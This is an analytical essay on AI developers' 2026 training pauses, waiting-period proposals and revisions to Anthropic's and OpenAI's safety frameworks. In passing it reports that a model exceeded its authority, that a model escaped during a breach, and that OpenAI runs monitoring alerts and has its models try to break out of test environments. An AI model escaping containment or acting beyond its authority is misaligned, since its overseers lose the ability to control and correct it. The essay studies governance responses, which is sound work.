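Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes the company's summer pauses. The main account of the later pauses comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, which carries a Reuters report, says that Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring,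 and they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is less informative because Anthropic didn't disclose how many of the issues were serious.

Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the purpose was to keep safety and security measures in step with development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post about Amodei's plans, gives a narrower condition, that Anthropic must first get better at flagging misuse. Neither account includes a numerical threshold, so outsiders could not tell when Anthropic had met the condition.

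### Incidents caused more pauses than thresholds did

Safety frameworks rely on test results to trigger a pause, but in 2026 developers usually paused after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's August pauses came closest to the intended sequence, because the company cited early evidence about Astra as well as the July incident. However, it restarted its largest run four days before it classified Astra as Critical, so the formal rule on halting development of Critical models probably didn't determine the timing.

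OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test, but its framework has no capability threshold for a model that exceeds its authority, so the company appears to have made the decision outside its published thresholds. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay, and that the company acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". His wording suggests that no threshold required that delay either.

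Incidents probably prompt pauses more easily because recognizing an incident doesn't require interpreting a confidence interval. But some harm may already have occurred by then. A developer that waits for an incident before pausing is also betting that the first serious one will be recoverable.

After the July incident, OpenAI also had to build safeguards while the work that needed them was paused. The company says that the new standards required substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its president, Greg Brockman, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems. This fits the earlier invented example, in which a developer that prepares late faces a longer delay, though OpenAI has not published what the same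 work would have cost if it had started sooner.

OpenAI has since adopted rules for stopping a single training run. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a small-scale if-then commitment that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

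Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in September that older safety frameworks mainly covered the release of finished models and that the focus now had to shift to how companies develop them. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. OpenAI's more cautious *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing such a run, but treats a full safety case as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

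The stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described in November add alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use. These reviews could catch a problem before it becomes an incident, but only if someone is willing to fail a run based on a document.

### A waiting period instead of a test

Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't require measuring how dangerous a model is. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes his reasoning that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives human researchers more time to study it.

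To check compliance, an evaluator needs the date when training ended and a record of what people used the model for. Compliance doesn't depend on benchmark scores, which can saturate or be disputed. Anthropic still has to judge which models advance the frontier and which research qualifies for the safety exemption. A tool that finds faults in training code, for example, could serve safety work or other research. A law would also have to cover unfinished versions of a model, since a developer could otherwise use one before training officially ended.

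Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for all developers, though the company says it may lengthen it. Two weeks is barely enough for outside testing. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon measurement, and OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to a firm designation. If another model's results were similarly ambiguous, a 14-day wait could end before its developer knew what the model could do, while a 60-day wait would leave about a month to act on the findings.

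The more a new model improves on the old one at research, the more waiting to use it slows development. Suppose the old model would need 90 days to help build the next generation. The new model could do the same work faster, but the developer must use the old one until the wait is over.

| Research speed with the new model | Days with no wait | Days with a 14-day wait | Days with a 60-day wait | Days with a 90-day wait |
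|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 72 | 75 | 84 | 90 |
| 2 times as fast | 45 | 52 | 75 | 90 |
| 5 times as fast | 18 | 29 | 66 | 90 |

If each model is only slightly better than the last, a 14-day wait adds about three days per generation. When a new model is five times as fast, the same wait adds 11 days to work that would otherwise take 18. This is roughly what Amodei means when he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it has little effect on ordinary progress but slows runaway progress more. In this example, a 90-day wait would keep the new model from contributing anything to its immediate successor.

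*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait alone delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock compare this with Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September, which argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

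The estimate depends on the underlying model's assumptions, so the ratio between the two waits is probably more informative than the exact number of days. It also leaves out the value of studying each model before it contributes to the next. A few weeks of study could matter a lot if researchers found a serious problem, even if superintelligence arrived on almost the same date.

### Six weeks in a close race

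Amodei called the pretraining delay "very substantial". According to Freedom Bunker's account of his argument, leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six months to a year. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a company's three-month lead over its nearest rival. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a rival that continued at full speed would end the delay with models able to complete tasks about 27% longer than at the start.

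These figures may overstate what Anthropic gives up. A company can improve its data and training code while it waits, so a pretraining run that starts six weeks late doesn't necessarily finish six weeks late. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. Large training runs get delayed for ordinary reasons, and a company has an interest in presenting such a delay as a precaution. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could compare the announcement with the original schedule.

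Even so, we could hardly expect a much longer delay from a company acting alone in such a close race. In November, Anthropic apparently had neither the clear lead nor the evidence of rivals' safety that would have obliged it to delay, so it seems to have done more than its policy required.

### What rivals did

No company is known to have stopped training because a rival had stopped. Rivals could hardly have matched OpenAI's August pause, because the company announced it in the past tense on August 18, when little or none of it remained. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how a delay in seeing a rival's progress can undermine pacing, and a delay in seeing a rival's restraint has a similar effect. A developer that hopes others will follow has to announce a pause when it begins and say how long it will last. Anthropic came closer to this on November 30, when its delay still had at least a month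 to run.

Rivals did match statements and procedures. Altman welcomed Amodei's September essay, promised to match its commitment on embedded evaluators, and said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. But The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had told staff that some other laboratories might refuse to slow down with OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that no industry-wide slowdown was needed and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

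Companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two weeks after OpenAI announced its August pause (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Freedom Bunker, a partisan blog, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on a coding index by Google's account. Those details need confirmation from a better source. Google must have trained these models well before it released them, so the release dates don't show whether it sped up, slowed down or ignored its rivals' pauses.

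Amodei (2026) expects restraint to spread mainly through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, although leading also accelerates the field. The race models don't include this mechanism. It could plausibly spread a testing practice or a publication habit, but it seems less likely to persuade a rival to give up six weeks of training.

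The market evidence is limited. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, but it hasn't published a figure for the harm. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. They had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors don't seem to have treated the delay as a disaster, but this was only a few hours of trading in a newly listed company with an already unsteady share price, and other news may have moved it.

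OpenAI may also have given up less by slowing down than it would have at another time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company closed new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. A company short of capacity can use chips freed from training to serve paying customers.

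This evidence comes from a few cases at a few companies, and most of it is self-reported. We hear about pauses that companies choose to announce and rarely about occasions when they considered a pause and carried on, so we can't estimate how often developers hold back when they should. We also can't tell from these cases whether a pause made a catastrophe less likely, or how likely a rival is to slow down when another developer does so first. That second likelihood decides the leader's choice in Fudenberg and Koh's example, but none of the pauses was public, clearly dated and long enough for a rival to respond while it was under way.

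### Asking for a common rule

Both companies have used their pauses to argue for limits on all developers. Employees had already asked for something similar in July. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* (Fist and Khan) reports that more than 1,300 people across every frontier AI company in the United States signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages supporting the letter.

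The letter calls for early preparation so that it's possible to slow down later. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, recommend steps that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small, such as making automated research more transparent and developing technology to verify agreements. If governments do impose pacing, Fist and Khan want the policy to single out the riskiest research activities and move people and computing power from those to safety work and practical uses of AI. Under this approach, a limit on automated AI research wouldn't have to slow innovation elsewhere.

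Amodei developed his proposals over two essays. The first, in September, had three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The second, on November 30, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of frontier development. The speed limit would be the 60-to-90-day wait, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei wants federal law to let states be stricter in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from liability.

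Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman. It would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and the limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI favours setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations.

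A common capability limit needs a common measure, and perplexity isn't yet good enough. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. OpenAI also calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The company leaves open who would enforce the limits. Amodei's waiting period could start before these problems are solved, but it limits only how soon a model contributes to its successors and would eventually allow models of any capability.

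### What the critics say

Some critics think the companies are still moving far too fast. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, believes the company is trying its best but agreed that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, warned that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

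The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's proposed law, including its treatment of states and liability. He objects mainly to the strategy behind it, in which Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, encouraging others to do both. He believes even the best safety practice is still woefully inadequate, so the benefit doesn't justify the race, particularly as Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being first. Mowshowitz also doubts the claim that good practices attract recruits, because candidates may praise a practice simply to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

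Amodei promises to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely. The promise sets no threshold, so it has the same weakness as a framework that says a company "may consider" pausing. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why he would notice in time if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. An answer would show how much of Amodei's position comes from fear of falling behind and how much from a belief that development should continue anyway.

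Other critics worry more about the people who would enforce a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, responded to the essay by saying that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects rules written around large laboratories to protect them from newcomers. This second objection applies less to the waiting period than to most rules, because the waiting period would affect only companies that train frontier models and would delay them rather than add paperwork.

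Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejects any pause because, he says, China won't pause. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay American companies by 126 days. If Chinese companies didn't slow down, that delay would use up about two thirds of a six-month lead or one third of a twelve-month lead, based on Amodei's figures for the lead.

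## Revising a commitment without emptying it

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause from its safety framework. The pledge had been in place for more than two years, and the company had announced no pause under it. Anthropic postponed a training run that November, when its framework no longer contained the pledge.

A developer that writes a commitment years ahead will get parts of it wrong, because it doesn't yet know which tests will work or which safeguards it can build. If it can never correct them, it may spend its effort on the wrong protections. But a commitment it can rewrite whenever compliance becomes difficult binds it very little. Even a law that punishes a developer for breaking its own policy has little effect if the developer can change the policy first.

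### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for the level its models had reached (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic kept the pledge but relaxed two testing rules it had recently failed to meet. It had just reviewed its first year under the policy and found four small lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety margin, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. The new version doubled the interval between full tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic had reasons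 for both changes, since hurried tests were worse and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence.

The table follows the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The last column is a judgement, and a few entries are borderline.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pledge to pause if safeguards are not ready | Starting point |
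| 2.0, October 2024 | Fewer fixed rules on testing; new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause pledge; new roadmap, risk reports and outside review | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
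| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of a doubling in AI progress; confirmation that Anthropic may still pause | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the higher weapons threshold | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; duty to disclose redactions; fewer staff see the complete risk report | Mixed |

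In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which the old policy had reserved for a later level, is now only on the industry list.

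Anthropic also took on new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report, which covers some models that only its staff can use and explains why the benefits justify the risks. It must get an outside review of the report if a model has crossed the threshold for AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Since version 3.2, it must also arrange a review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, though it may keep that review private. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that it does not regard as hard commitments.

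### What the roadmap has produced

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive that preserves the goals' old wording, shows that the company finished a report on data retention three days early and met a goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. For the jailbreak goal, it built an automated system and compared it with outside volunteers on 24 combinations of question and safety filter. The system matched or beat the best human attempt on all 24 and took a day or two, while the volunteers had taken weeks or months. However, the comparison covered only biological weapons, and the original goal also included chemical ones.

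Anthropic loosened other goals. It had planned to finish studying an extremely secure research environment by May 15, but ten days before the deadline it postponed it to September 30 so that staff could work on broader security. In October it declared the goal broadly achieved, although it had put little work into the physical security controls that the goal included. It also retired a goal on keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how they should behave, 18 days after the target date. One reason was its finding that a new check on training data had caught nothing that existing reviews missed. But Anthropic had also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, so it missed part of the goal.

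Outsiders can see all this because Anthropic keeps the old text and explains each change. It still grades itself.

On October 19, Anthropic (2026) added a goal on the pace of AI development. Its existing proposals to governments aim to stop companies from deploying dangerous systems, but it now thinks policymakers may also need to limit the pace of development, because automated research could advance faster than safety work. By January 15, 2027, it will publish a policy framework for this or explain why it has decided not to. Either document would meet the goal. A companion goal is to propose, by December 15, 2026, how governments can support embedded evaluators.

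The roadmap also shows what Anthropic gave up by dropping the pause pledge. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its broadest security goal isn't due until July 1, 2027. Under the old pledge, that gap could have stopped development, but now it leads to a delay only if one of the conditions about competitors applies.

### Karnofsky's case for dropping the pledge

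Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its original commitments, led the work on version 3.0. He thinks hard commitments damaged the company's judgement about its own models. As GovAI summarises the argument, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Karnofsky believes a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Defences against jailbreaks on weapons questions were both, and he credits the old policy with getting many departments to build them. But he saw no way to reach the higher levels of security in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

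He also doubts that it would help for Anthropic to pause alone, because companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity and Anthropic would look alarmist in the present political climate. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough to promise a pause.

The incentive he describes also appears in the earlier invented example, where a developer loses 3 for each month of delay. Suppose it would lose 60 if outsiders discovered that it had falsely denied crossing a threshold, and that they would discover this 30% of the time. The expected loss from denial is then 18, which equals six months of delay, so the developer will admit the crossing if its safeguards need less than six more months and deny it if they need longer.

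Dropping the duty to delay removes a developer's reason to deny that its model has crossed a threshold, but so does better detection of false denials. With 12 months of work left, the developer would lose 36 by delaying, and it would admit the crossing if outsiders had more than a 60% chance of exposing a false denial. Anthropic dropped the duty in February and improved detection in October by letting METR's evaluators into the company. If evaluators with that access decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, the objection that a binding pause encourages false denials would be much weaker, but the problem of safeguards that nobody can build in time would remain.

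Anthropic's conduct fits part of his account. In May 2025, under the old pledge, it treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly over a weapons threshold when it had the required safeguards ready. On February 10, 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, along with the duty to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. It had already done some of that work in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

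If the pledge caused the pressure, Anthropic should have found it easier to admit crossing a threshold once the pledge was gone. But in August, a month after narrowing the definition of its remaining AI research threshold, it still placed itself just below that threshold. Some of the old pressure may remain, because crossing the threshold can still lead to an outside review or a delay.

The evidence on one lab stopping alone is also mixed. In Gan's race model, one lab that nearly stops achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, but Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing first can pay off if a rival is likely to join. None of the pauses in 2026 gave rivals a fair chance to join. A long pause with an announced start and end would be a better test, and Karnofsky's view would gain support if rivals used the pause to pull ahead.

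### Mowshowitz on broken promises

Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would. He also gives it credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes the next one harder to trust, including for the rivals and governments with which Anthropic hopes to coordinate.

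He cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. In a public exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were, without claiming that they would never move.

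The policy had always allowed revisions, and from version 2.0 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, whereas the earlier exception, as Mowshowitz points out, applied when someone else had crossed one or was about to.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's staff gave people a stronger impression than the text supported. There is less evidence about how many people took a job or supported the company because of that impression, and Karnofsky has seen few specific examples. Dated statements from people who made such decisions would help settle the question. Either way, a company can reduce the harm by giving people enough notice to reconsider before the rule changes.

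Mowshowitz also predicted that Anthropic would keep releasing models almost regardless of its safeguards, and promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at real sacrifice. The six-week delay to pretraining in November is the first serious test of that prediction, although people could dispute whether it counts as extended. The delay also weakens a worry from his companion post that Anthropic would lose the practical ability to pause without a pledge. But a company that pauses only when it chooses can pick a moment when it has little to lose.

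### GovAI's assessment

GovAI's reviewers disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think losing the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a risk report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and defends going ahead won't provoke the same reaction. They worry about this less than other critics do, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause.

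They value the risk reports most for covering internal models and for explaining why Anthropic decided to proceed, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way at the time. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had in place. But they think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys highly capable models. Neither would have required it to stop while rivals continued. They add that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can solve the problem.

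### Telling learning from erosion

A company may revise a commitment because it has learned something or because it wants to escape a duty, and the new text may be the same in both cases. Outsiders have to look at the circumstances to tell which reason applies.

| What to check | Suggests learning | Suggests erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | It rests on evidence the company lacked when it made the promise | The company could have given it on the first day |
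| Timing | No model is close to the rule | A model has reached the rule or soon will |
| Direction | Some changes make costly duties stricter | Costly duties only become looser |
| Replacement | A new duty covers the same danger | Nothing covers the danger |
| Later conduct | The company meets the new standard | It misses the new standard too |

Anthropic rewrote its higher weapons threshold in version 3.3 after conceding that the old text, read literally, already covered many models. The timing suggests that Anthropic was weakening the commitment, but it also had a reason for the change, because the old wording described significant help to a team of experts, which an ordinary research tool might provide. A model now has to replace the rare specialist the team would otherwise need to recruit. The new threshold is easier to reach in one respect, because it covers weapons with effects comparable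 to those of COVID-19, while the old one required damage "far beyond" COVID-19. The roadmap still used the old standard in October, so Anthropic had two public descriptions of the same danger.

The evidence of erosion is stronger for the AI research threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress would not count as crossing it, however much AI was contributing. Suppose progress would fall to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the speed of research, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady rate doesn't show. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic made it when its own models were close to the threshold.

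Since May 2025, Anthropic has mostly tightened its duties to disclose and loosened those that could delay a model. It has behaved better than these changes suggest, since it delayed a training run that its policy probably allowed. But rivals can't base their own plans on such restraint unless Anthropic commits to it.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI revises its framework less often. In the second version, from April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion, saying it didn't meet the new definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced because the first version had included a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another outside reader preferred the new structure and welcomed its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But the same reader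 said the document wasn't "much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite, saying that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. According to Constantin, most of the text dates from December 2023, and OpenAI decided to rewrite it because of Astra's possible Critical capability and the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This sort of new evidence justifies a revision.

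It's less clear who is doing the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI announced the rewrite while it was still assessing Astra, but it didn't change the threshold to suit the model. On September 1, it placed Astra at the Critical level under the existing definition. But the 2025 text hadn't specified the safeguards standard for that level, and OpenAI described the required safeguards in the same post that announced Astra's designation, so it wrote that part of the rule for a model that already had to meet it.

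OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though its practices have changed. In November, it reported that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their test environments. Until OpenAI puts such practices into its framework, outsiders can't tell which ones it is committed to keeping.

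### A procedure for revision

Anthropic published a finished text in February without advance notice, and OpenAI gave notice in August without providing a text. A better procedure would provide the text with advance notice and make it difficult to loosen a rule for the benefit of a particular model. The last column of the table contains new proposals, which neither company has adopted.

| Rule | Closest existing practice | New proposal |
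|---|---|---|
| State in advance what justifies a change | In 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards | List the acceptable reasons, such as a failed safeguard or a saturated test |
| Give notice | Anthropic publishes each new version no later than the day it takes effect | Publish the full draft and the reasons 90 days before loosening anything |
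| Tighten at once, loosen later | None | Treat a mixed revision as two, so that only the looser part has to wait |
| Have an outsider compare old and new | Anthropic publishes a changelog, and groups such as GovAI make their own comparisons | Before the change, an independent reviewer marks every old duty as kept, tightened, loosened or dropped |
| Don't loosen a rule while judging a model against it | OpenAI applied its existing threshold to Astra | Start the freeze at the warning trigger, and include the required safeguards |

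The 90-day wait would not be enough without the freeze. In the earlier example, a developer passes its warning trigger as much as eight months before the threshold. It could publish a looser rule that week, wait 90 days, and have the new rule in force about five months before its model reaches the threshold. If the freeze begins at the trigger, the developer has to judge that model by the rule it had at that point.

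The outside comparison matters most for large rewrites. Anthropic's version history includes marked-up text for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. Marked-up text would help readers little with a complete rewrite, because almost every line would have changed. A list of the old duties would show immediately that the pause pledge had been dropped.

Karnofsky would probably object to splitting a revision in two. He thinks the roadmap is incompatible with the old pledge because staff can't plan both for what is achievable and for whatever would make the risk very low. Under these rules, Anthropic could have started its risk reports in February 2026 but would have had to keep the pledge until late May. Three months of conflicting priorities seems acceptable because it would give employees, rivals and governments time to respond.

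A more serious objection is that companies will promise less if promises are hard to take back. To limit this, a developer can label a new duty as provisional and give it an expiry date, so nobody mistakes it for a lasting promise. The developer also needs a way to act quickly when a safeguard turns out to be harmful or useless. It could replace the safeguard at once if the reviewer agrees the substitute is at least as strong. If there is no substitute, it could publish an exception that ends after 90 days and leaves the rule unchanged.

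A company could also get around the revision procedure by changing it first, so any change to the procedure has to count as a loosening. Anthropic's board now approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Giving the trust a veto over any loosening would make the procedure harder to remove.

### Applying the procedure to version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 14, 2025, changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require the company to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard.

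Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog. The weapons threshold concerned many people getting access to an unguarded model, and a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. Few employees could have stolen the model. The risk from automated research came mainly from sabotage by the AI and generally didn't depend on theft.

Under the proposed procedure, the reviewer would classify the change as a loosening, because Anthropic would have to defend against fewer people. The reviewer would then ask what new evidence supported the change. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about how an attack would happen, and the changelog cites no test or incident. The company could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard in 2024, so it would have to present the change as correcting a mistake.

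Anthropic was presumably already assessing Opus 4 when it changed the footnote, so the freeze would have kept the old standard in force for that model. The company could have met that standard, delayed the release, or published a temporary exception specifying which insiders it couldn't yet stop. The draft footnote would have been open to comment from May 14 and could have applied to later models from August 12.

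Anthropic might well have ended up with the same footnote. But the public would have learned whether the company could have met the old standard in May 2025, which isn't clear from the changelog. If it could have, the revision looks like a correction that happened to come at an awkward time. If it couldn't, Anthropic changed the rule just before it would have had to delay a model or admit it was making an exception.
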